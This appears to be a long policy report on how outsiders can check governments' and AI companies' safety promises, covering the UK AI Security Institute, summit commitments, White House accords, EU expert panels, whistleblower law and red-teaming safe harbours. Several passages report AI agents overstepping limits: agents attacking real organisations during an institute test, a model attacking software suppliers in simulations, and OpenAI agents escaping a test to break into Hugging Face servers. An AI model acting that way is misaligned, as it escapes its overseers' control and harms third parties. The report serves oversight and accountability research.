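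Staff at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, may have less protection if they object. In October a coalition of research and statistical associations protested that the department had removed an explicit ban on political interference with data and explicit protection for whistleblowers from its scientific integrity policy. COPAFS's *Request to Reconsider Specific Revisions* (2026) is mainly about economic and population statistics and does not mention AI.

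AISI is part of the government. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. That gave the institute influence, but it meant that the same person was helping to produce the evidence and advising on policy.

Yet AISI has published findings that embarrassed it. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test of hacking ability. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations on the live internet. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* gave a full technical account on 4 August, a week later, which is quick for any public body admitting a serious mistake. In October the institute published posts on its new security measures and on why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved as it did.

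The institute was slower to meet Parliament. The Commons business committee asked for a meeting in July 2026 as part of its inquiry into AI and work, and waited almost two months for a reply. The institute then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

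### The letter to the prime minister

The AI Security Institute's directors wrote to Burnham on 29 November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and he quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they warned that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The directors also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems.

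Burnham decided to release the four pages from the AI Security Institute (2026). The Prime Minister's Office put them on the government's website about ten minutes after announcing that he had asked for them to be published. This helped outsiders, who could read the experts' warning, including their admission that they were highly uncertain, on the day the prime minister used it.

The letter's release is much weaker evidence that the institute can speak freely. The letter supported the urgent international agreement that Burnham was about to propose. He might have been slower to release one that told him to stop waiting for other countries and pass a British law. The letter was released only a day after it was dated, so the directors may also have expected publication and written more carefully as a result. Outsiders also do not know how many earlier warnings the institute sent, because there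 is no public list of its advice.

A standing duty to publish would stop ministers from choosing when findings are released. Parliament could require the institute to publish an assessment of frontier risks every three months, and to publish within, say, 14 days whenever it warned ministers of a serious new danger. Unwelcome findings would then come out on the same schedule as welcome ones, and a missing assessment would be obvious. MPs could also compare successive assessments and ask what had changed.

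The main objection to making every letter public is that officials would put less in writing and might give their frank views by phone instead. Parliament could reduce this risk by limiting the duty to publish to the evidence, meaning what the institute tested, what it found and how sure it is. Advice on what ministers should do could remain private. The Climate Change Committee has to publish its recommendations too, but it was set up as an independent body, while AISI is part of a government department.

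### When withholding results is justified

Security is a good reason to withhold particular methods. A report on how a model helped testers make a pathogen, or how they got past its safeguards, could help an attacker do the same. But the Kimi K3 report shows that an institute can publish scores, sample sizes and limits without including a usable attack. Delaying publication also helps. Software researchers commonly report a flaw privately, allow time for a repair and then publish, and AISI has worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting that practice to AI safeguards.

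The secrecy around the American framework under executive order 14409 goes well beyond what security requires. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that when the White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised the framework, it withheld the document, the measures used in the tests and the date on which companies would start using them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the document was still unpublished on 10 September. Keeping the test questions secret is defensible, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but it is hard to see how anyone could misuse the start date.

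Companies have a fair claim to secrecy before a launch, since an early report could reveal a model's abilities and launch date to competitors. The claim is much weaker once the model is on sale. AISI published its post on Claude Opus 4.5 two days after release, which shows that an institute can respect a launch date and still publish promptly. If a full report would expose trade secrets, the institute could publish a one-page summary with the dates of access, the areas tested, the main findings and whether the developer had fixed the problems.

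Vetted outsiders could check tests whose results have to stay secret. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. But an extra review would take time, and the government has at most 30 days with a model. The centres would also be less independent of the government than of the companies, since the Defense Department pays them. They could catch a badly designed test, but might be reluctant to report that officials had ignored a test's result.

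The hardest argument to answer against publishing damaging results is that an institute may then see fewer models, because companies that let testers in voluntarily can stop. AISI has taken this risk at least once, in September 2026, when it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. One such report can't show that the risk is small, because outsiders don't know what the institute has decided not to publish, or whether any company has since restricted its access.

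A legal right of access would largely remove the problem, because developers could no longer punish the institute for publishing by shutting it out. While in opposition, Labour promised to make developers share their test data, which came close to such a right. Until Parliament passes such a law, the institute could at least publish each year how many times developers refused or delayed access and how many reports it withheld at their request.

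## Following up summit declarations and agreements with companies

Politicians who announce summit declarations and agreements with companies often create no body to check whether they are kept. These promises therefore usually have no equivalent of the select committee that can follow up a British minister's promise, or the auditor that can follow up an American agency's. The next summit has a new host with its own agenda, and nobody is responsible for opening it with a list of what governments promised last time. Most of the checking falls to volunteers, such as the Toronto team that scores the G7, or to interested academics.

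### What governments promised at Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments made two promises that an outsider can follow up. The leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea agreed to expand the number of AI safety institutes, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, the points at which a frontier model's risks would count as severe unless reduced. One example was a model that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The ministers wanted proposals ready to discuss before the next summit, in Paris. China took part in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement.

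Shared thresholds would have been useful because governments would have agreed in advance on what was too dangerous to release without further protection. They could then have argued about whether a particular model had crossed a threshold, which tests can help determine. Without shared thresholds, each company sets its own and can change them.

Governments kept the promise about institutes. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about an earlier set of pledges, reports that the institutes' new network met in November 2024 and set out six principles for assessing risk.

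The work on thresholds began but then faded. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, invited public comments on them in the summer of 2024, but neither the Paris declaration of February 2025 nor the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 sets any. The summits' focus had changed. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted that the rhetoric at Paris emphasised AI's benefits over its risks. Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, and the US both refused to sign the Paris declaration.

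Officials may have exchanged drafts in private, so the proposals for thresholds are best marked "not publicly verifiable". But two summits have passed without shared thresholds, and no government has announced that the work on them is over, so a coder can reasonably record the shared thresholds as a lapse by silence.

The EU has probably come closest to the original idea. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to define risk tiers based on what their models can measurably do. But each developer defines its own tiers, so two companies can put the same model in different ones.

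### The companies' safety frameworks

The companies' commitments at Seoul are easier to check. Sixteen AI companies signed a separate set of voluntary commitments at the summit, and four more joined later. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit. This promise can be verified because it specifies who must publish what, and by when. In the framework, each company was to set its own thresholds and explain what it would do if a model reached them. In the extreme case, the signatories undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

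According to Zhang and colleagues, twelve of the twenty signatories had published such a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The eight that had not include all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) and five from elsewhere. Governing parties keep about the same share of their election pledges, 60%, although publishing a document is much easier than most of what parties promise.

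A monitor needs a rule for drafts and late frameworks. xAI published a draft framework as the Paris summit opened and a final version that August. A monitor can count this as late under a strict rule or on time under a lenient one, as long as it applies the same rule to all twenty companies.

Anyone updating the count now should also consider why a company published. Since 1 January 2026, a California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A signatory that publishes its first framework this winter may be doing so to comply with state law, in which case the summit doesn't deserve the credit. The change is still an improvement for the public, because a state can fine a company that ignores its own framework.

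Companies can also change a published framework, which the Seoul text allows if they explain their reasons in public. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its framework and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. It cited collective action problems, meaning that a company that pauses alone may fall behind others that don't. The policy director of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, worried that giving up clear thresholds could produce a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises too gradually for anyone to react.

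Anthropic explained itself, as its Seoul commitment requires. But it had also undertaken not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds, and it has at least weakened that undertaking by no longer promising to pause. The two belong in separate rows, with "kept" for the explanation and "weakened" for the undertaking on risk. Other people may read the text differently, and the governments that hosted the summit set up no body that could rule on whether a company had broken its commitment.

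### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

President Biden's White House had taken a similar approach a year before Seoul, announcing eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but it created no means of monitoring them. At the time, Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* called the text vague about accountability, enforcement and timelines. The companies had agreed to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues, and the article warned, correctly, that American legislation might take a long time.

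The White House had not arranged for anyone to check whether companies kept their commitments, so Wang and colleagues did. They first broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. One commitment, for example, was to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. This commitment became three indicators, which required a company to show that it stored the weights securely, had a programme for detecting insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it.

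The researchers then searched, by hand and with an AI search tool, for what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. They accepted only the companies' own documents, not leaks or press reports. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people awarding points at random, at the same rate as in the final scores, would have agreed about half the time. The scores therefore involve a fair amount of judgement, partly, the team says, because the commitments are vague.

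Companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do and where they fail | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models for dangerous behaviour, inside and outside the company | 35% |
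| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The abstract gives 17% for the last row instead of 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, a data company. The detailed results give it 100% on model weights, but the introduction lists it among the companies that scored zero. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

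The top score is inflated because half of the 16 companies made no models that generate audio or images. They received full credit even though they had no such content to mark. Without those points, the overall average falls from 53% to 50%.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence to award a point. Some companies may protect their weights well but prefer not to describe how. In other respects the scoring was generous, because the researchers took companies at their word and gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The 53% is therefore a better measure of how much companies were willing to disclose than of what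 they did, which it could understate or overstate.

The result on information sharing is the most useful for judging the government. The companies had agreed to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other. The researchers found evidence that two of the 16, OpenAI and Anthropic, had shared non-public information with the US government through agreements with its AI safety institute. The government would have known whether others had too. It could have spared outsiders from guessing by publishing a list of the companies that had shared information with it, without revealing what they shared.

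Wang and colleagues recommend that each company publish a report six months after making such commitments, showing what it did about each one and which of those actions it would not have taken otherwise. The second part matters because the earliest signatories scored 69% and the second group 45%, and the researchers suspect that the earlier group's existing practices already matched the commitments more closely. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order did not cancel the commitments. As far as the public record shows, they are still in force and no one in government is responsible for them.

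### The White House accord of September 2026

Trump's White House made its own agreement with companies on 29 September 2026. Most reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but some, such as Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, so a search needs both names. The agreement is two pages long, including a page for signatures.

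The six signatories committed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee it all. Mascellino reports that the controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

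At first it was unclear who would follow this up. Trump told reporters that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that within days he would name someone to oversee the agreement, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Read the deal*. By December the closest thing to this group was the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of administration officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It met the companies, and on 3 December the White House published a set of dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

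| Deadline | What each company will do | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who leads it and whom they report to |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, the date and the scope of the work |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
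| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | The standards, or at least a summary |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have independent directors meet as a committee and check compliance | The date of the meeting and who attended |

The dates are an improvement. The Biden White House set none for its commitments, and a monitor can now mark a company as late on 1 January. But the roadmap is the only item a company has to announce. It could do everything else in the table on time without telling the public, and the last promise is only to "aim" to hold a meeting.

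A company that promises to hire an auditor also commits to much less than one that promises to be audited. Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive its first report in 2028 and still have kept its promise.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord also doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or set the scope so narrowly that the auditor never looked at the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules about who may do them, but the argument is sound. The remedies would also cost little.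 Auditors would disclose their other business with the company, explain their methods and list what they left out.

Under the accord, the companies have not promised to publish the audits. They have promised to fix the faults that auditors find, but they have not set a deadline or agreed to hold back a model in the meantime. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, are not among the six companies, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was at the White House that day. Trump seemed doubtful about outside inspection, telling reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

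Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made the most basic criticism in October, in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler 2026). He objected that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December dates have not changed this, since each company will still write its own roadmap, set its own minimum standards and choose its own auditor.

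Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, is friendlier to the accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes it as a path towards self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", while accepting that it leaves questions unanswered. There is a reasonable case for starting with a voluntary accord. Nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model, and, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, voluntary measures let companies try different approaches before a government fixes one in law. The accord also got six rival companies to accept outside auditors in principle when Congress had passed nothing.

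But companies can learn from each other's experiments, and the public can judge them, only if the companies publish the results. The Cato argument therefore seems to depend on publication even more than Wheeler's does. An earlier Brookings article, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), suggests a compromise. AI executives had proposed to the G7 in the summer that companies and governments set standards together, and the article advised the leaders to accept if civil society took part and someone could enforce the standards. The same conditions would suit the accord.

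Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement, but the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, may provide one. It can act against companies that deceive the public, which might include a company that announced an independent audit and didn't have one. Duball noticed that Trump left out the commission when he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The commission can only act on a specific public statement, which is another reason to press the companies to make such statements.

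A researcher who wants to follow the accord could send all six companies the same five questions, one for each row of the table, in the first week of January. The researcher could then publish all 30 results, marking any unanswered question "no reply".

### International review

Several international bodies already collect reports on AI or on government promises. They differ in who has to report and whether anyone checks the reports.

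| Arrangement | Who reports | Who checks | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework for the G7 code of conduct | AI developers that volunteer | Nobody audits the answers | Each organisation's answers |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Governments that have joined | A conference of the same governments | Left to the conference |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Forty experts, on the science | The panel does not assess governments | A summary report every year |
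| Open Government Partnership | Member governments | Researchers whom the partnership commissions | An assessment of each country's commitments |

The OECD framework follows up the code of conduct that the G7 issued in October 2023. The G7 asked the OECD to design a common questionnaire, which opened in February 2025 and covers how an organisation identifies risks, tests and protects its models, and deals with incidents. Twenty organisations answered in the first round. Readers can compare their answers because the questions were the same, which is impossible with the assorted blog posts and policies that Wang's team had to search. But participation is voluntary, and the OECD does not verify the answers. The G7 governments don't answer a questionnaire themselves, so the framework can't be used to check whether they kept their own promises from the same summits.

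Governments that join the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence must report on what they have done to apply it to public bodies and private companies, first within two years of joining and then periodically. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can also join the convention. The reports go to a conference of the parties, which decides on their format and procedure, so governments will be judging each other. The treaty does not oblige them to publish the reports.

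Nobody can yet tell how well this works. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and could not take effect for at least three months, so no country's first report can have been due before January 2027. The convention will also have limited value for frontier safety, because it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, which include much of the testing of dangerous capabilities.

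The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They summarise existing research on AI's risks and opportunities for a yearly meeting of governments, and their work must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. So the panel may report that nobody has a reliable way to control a highly capable model, but it won't report that a particular government broke a promise to fund work on the problem. Its findings are still useful for checking outcomes, because they provide an assessment of whether the risks are growing that doesn't come from the governments under scrutiny.

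The Open Government Partnership is the least known of the four in AI policy and has the method best suited to checking promises. Governments and campaigners founded it in 2011 to make states more open, and it has more than 70 member countries. Each member works with civil society groups on an action plan, which usually runs for two years and contains a list of commitments. The partnership's Independent Reporting Mechanism then commissions researchers, who work in two steps:

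- When the plan comes out, they assess whether each commitment is specific enough to verify and how much it could change if the government carried it out.
- When the plan ends, they assess whether the government completed each commitment and what difference it made.

The government and the public can comment on drafts, but the researchers write the final text. This procedure avoids several faults of other scoring schemes. The researchers judge ambition before they know the result and separately from completion, and they look for outcomes as well as outputs. If a government leaves its commitments vague, the researchers say so in a published assessment. A government that repeatedly ignores the partnership's rules goes under review and can lose its status as an active member, which is a mild penalty but a stronger one than any AI summit has.

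The partnership covers open government, so a promise to be open about testing frontier models for biological risks would fit, but a promise to do the testing would not. Britain put algorithmic transparency in its plan for 2021 to 2023, and it could add a commitment to publish each year which frontier models the AI Security Institute had tested before release. Independent researchers would then have to report on whether Britain had kept this commitment, and no new institution would be needed. The weakness is that governments decide what goes into their plans, so ministers can refuse a commitment that campaigners ask for.

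### A permanent secretariat for the summits

None of these bodies follows up on the promises governments make at AI summits, but a small permanent secretariat could. After each summit, it would list each promise with the party responsible and the deadline, and ask the governments to correct the list. Before the next summit, it would collect a short progress report from each government, have outside researchers check the reports, and publish the results.

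If a secretariat had existed after the Seoul summit, it would have asked in June 2024 which of the 28 signatories was leading the work on risk thresholds. If none was, governments would have known eight months before the Paris summit, while there was still time to find one. The secretariat could not have made them agree on a threshold, but if they had dropped the work, they would have had to do so publicly.

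States sometimes pay for scrutiny of themselves, contrary to the usual objection that they will not. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its members pay for it to send experts from some member countries to assess others and to publish the findings, including embarrassing reports on rich and powerful members. Many governments also help fund the Open Government Partnership. The G7 has published reports on its own development promises since 2010, though its members write those themselves.

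The money laundering task force has advantages that the AI summits lack, however. Governments fund it because weak controls in one country let criminals move money through all the others, and because banks are suspicious of countries on its public list of offenders. It also has a fixed membership and detailed standards to check countries against, while the AI summits have neither. A country can sign one declaration and refuse the next, as Britain and the US did, and most of the text is too vague for anyone to show that a government has broken it. A dangerous model released in one country could harm the rest, so governments have a similar interest in each other's conduct, but few have acted on it.

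A more serious version of the objection is that governments would fund a secretariat and then keep it from criticizing them. They could insist on approving each report by consensus, which would let the country that had done least veto the passage about itself. They could also cut the budget after a critical report. The host of the next summit would have a motive to delay publication to keep the atmosphere friendly. An office that only restated what governments had told it might be worse than none, since ministers could cite it as proof that someone was checking.

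The design can deal with some of this. The office should have a budget fixed for several years, publish without needing approval, and print governments' objections alongside its findings. Ten staff at £200,000 each, including overheads, would cost £2 million a year, less than 1% of the £240 million that Britain has set aside for its AI Security Institute. A few willing governments could pay for this, perhaps with charitable foundations. Because declarations are public, the office could assess every signatory without its permission, whether or not it contributed.

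Without the support of the larger powers, such an office would have less access to officials and would rely more on published evidence, as the Toronto researchers do. The US is unlikely to help while Trump is president, because he resists international limits on AI. Full-time staff with a list and a deadline would still find out more than anyone does now.

Governments could get part of the benefit without a secretariat by writing the follow-up into the promise itself. Britain has the best opportunity, because it is still drafting the Manchester Compact for the G20. Two sentences would be enough, one requiring each member to publish a progress report by a fixed date and one naming an independent body to assess it. They will be much easier to include in 2027 than to add after the leaders have signed.

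## What outside researchers need: access, protection and independence

If an independent body were named to assess the Manchester Compact, its staff would still need evidence to assess. Even the AI Security Institute's much simpler claim that it regularly tests leading AI systems before release is hard to check, because a researcher would need seven things to do so.

| Need | For this claim | Can an outsider usually get it? |
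|---|---|---|
| Documents | The institute's agreements with developers | The announcements, but not the terms |
| Data | Every new frontier model, with dates of testing and release | No |
| Access to models or testers | An interview with someone who ran the tests, or a chance to rerun them | Rarely |
| Technical skill | Enough to tell a serious test from a token one | Yes, though AI companies pay more for it |
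| Time | Checks repeated over several years | Only while the funding lasts |
| Legal safety | No lawsuit for the researcher, no dismissal for the source | It depends on the country and the employer |
| Money | Salaries and perhaps computing power | Some, often from interested parties |

Outside researchers most lack data and access, and a bigger grant can't provide them because governments and companies hold the missing information. Freedom-of-information requests can slowly produce some of it. Technical skill matters less than one might expect. The Stanford team that tracked Biden's executive order mostly needed a search engine, a spreadsheet and the patience to keep checking.

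### The EU's panel of 60 experts

The EU has gone further than Britain or the US in giving outside experts a formal role. Its AI Act created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains how the panel can raise an alarm:

1. The Commission chooses the members. It took applications from June to September 2025 and appointed 60 people on 1 June 2026, for renewable terms of two years.
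2. Members come to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the legal conditions for "systemic risk".
3. The panel votes. A simple majority can issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that sets out the facts and the reasons for concern.
4. The Commission decides how to respond. It may demand information from the developer, test the model or request safety measures. It may also designate the model as a systemic risk, which obliges the developer to reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

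Members who lack the evidence for an alert can ask the AI Office to demand documents from a developer. A third of the panel has to support the request, and the AI Office can refuse it.

Outsiders cannot verify whether the panel has ever issued an alert. The institute's explainer lists opinions, recommendations and records of hearings among the panel's publications, but not alerts. The panel has existed for only six months, and the Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months.

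The panel's rules on conflicts of interest are strict. Members may not work for a model provider or have a contract with one during their term, and they must publish a declaration of interests, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. But the panel was designed to help the Commission monitor companies, and it is a poor check on the Commission, which picks the members and binds them to confidentiality. If the panel warned of a dangerous model and officials delayed acting on the warning, the public would want to know about the delay at least as much as about the model. The Commission could publish the date of each alert immediately and its response within, say, three months, leaving out the technical details.

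### Vetted researchers and platform data

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on very large online platforms and search engines, lets researchers choose their own questions. Article 40 gives "vetted researchers" a right to internal company data if they need it to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content.

*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes how researchers apply to a national regulator for access to a company's data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. If they qualify, the regulator sends the company a "reasoned request" on their behalf. The company can suggest how to provide access, but the regulator makes the final decision under the European Commission's detailed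 rules.

The results so far are poor. By 20 May 2026, seven months after the procedure opened, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). A Commission official told her that the process was improving. The day before, regulators had met the platforms to prepare for the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). New procedures are often slow, and the first approvals may since have come through. But researchers had still received no data under the law more than three and a half years after the EU adopted it in October 2022. A similar delay would be worse in AI, because several generations of models would be released and replaced in that time.

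The panel can act on a suspicion about a frontier model, but only its 60 members can use this route. Any qualified academic can use Article 40, but it covers companies only in their role as platforms and search engines. Most journalists can't become vetted researchers because they don't belong to a research organisation.

Neither scheme covers records held by governments, so vetted researchers cannot apply to read the AI Security Institute's test logs. Parliament could adapt the European procedure by letting researchers apply to an independent regulator, perhaps the Information Commissioner, for confidential access to the institute's records. The institute could propose a secure reading room instead of a download, but the regulator would decide.

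### Whistleblower laws

Outsiders often learn what to ask for from someone inside. The legal protection for these people varies a good deal.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower directive, as extended by the AI Act | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | Applies to the Act since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers' staff who assess or manage the gravest risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
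| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal employees | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, or a "substantial and specific" danger to the public | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former staff of AI companies | Lawbreaking, or a "substantial and specific" danger | Bill in Congress since May 2025 |

The EU's AI Office opened an online channel for confidential reports in November 2025. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects people who go public, but generally only if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. California requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

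In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that the danger test in the federal bill matters most because many of the worst risks from AI are not yet illegal. California's test is much harder to meet, since the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who foresaw that a model might break out of a test and into another company's servers could hardly be sure that the risk met either threshold.

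Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill. It would give people who suffer retaliation reinstatement, back pay and damages, according to a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a broader draft, also has a section on retaliation. All three were still proposals in August.

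Confidentiality agreements can silence people whom no whistleblower law covers. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained in an open letter that such agreements kept them from voicing concerns.

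The people who matter most for checking governments work in the testing institutes. The federal law covers staff at the American centre, though the Commerce Department has removed an explicit mention of whistleblowers from its scientific integrity policy. British law protects civil servants who report dangers to health and safety, but not if the disclosure is itself a crime, as it may be under the Official Secrets Act. Most of these laws also favour reports to an employer or an authority. A researcher who receives a tip shouldn't assume that the source is legally protected, and should suggest that the source get legal advice before saying more.

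### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR, which published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. By 1 October OpenAI had fired both of them and a safety colleague, Jasmine Wang.

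OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not connect the firings with METR. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that disappearing messages were switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety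 group Redwood Research.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They believe their dealings with outsiders never went beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says OpenAI's complaint was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.

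Much of the dispute is about what the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers say the company was still writing the policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the policies with their dates. The disappearing messages would make an employer suspicious, but they don't show that anyone shared a secret, because cautious people also use them for ordinary conversations.

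Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They wanted answers by 13 November but, as members of the minority party, could not compel OpenAI to respond.

Even if OpenAI is entirely right about the three employees, the firings matter for the White House Accord because it relies on outside auditors. Auditors learn a lot from staff who know where the problems are. If employees fear they could lose their jobs for speaking frankly to an auditor, an audit may find little even when the company hires its auditor by 31 December, as promised. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI says it stands by its safety commitments. The researchers are holding it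 to Sam Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The White House could ask all six signatories to publish rules on what staff may tell an auditor and to promise not to punish anyone who follows them.

### Testing without permission

Researchers who test models themselves face different legal risks. To repeat the British and American hacking tests on a closed American model, a researcher would have to ask it to write attack code, which developers' terms of use generally forbid. The company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue, and even a weak threat may stop a graduate student.

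In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, for testing in good faith and reporting flaws responsibly. US law only partly protects such researchers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't prevent a company from suing. In 2024 the US government declined to add an exemption for AI safety research to its copyright rules.

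A safe harbour could also protect criminals who call themselves researchers. Longpre and his co-authors propose that independent reviewers help decide who qualifies. Legislators could also limit the protection to testers who avoid real people's systems and report flaws before publishing them. With those limits, the case for legislation is strong, because outsiders could then check a government's test results on models that the government can't share.

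### Who pays the monitors

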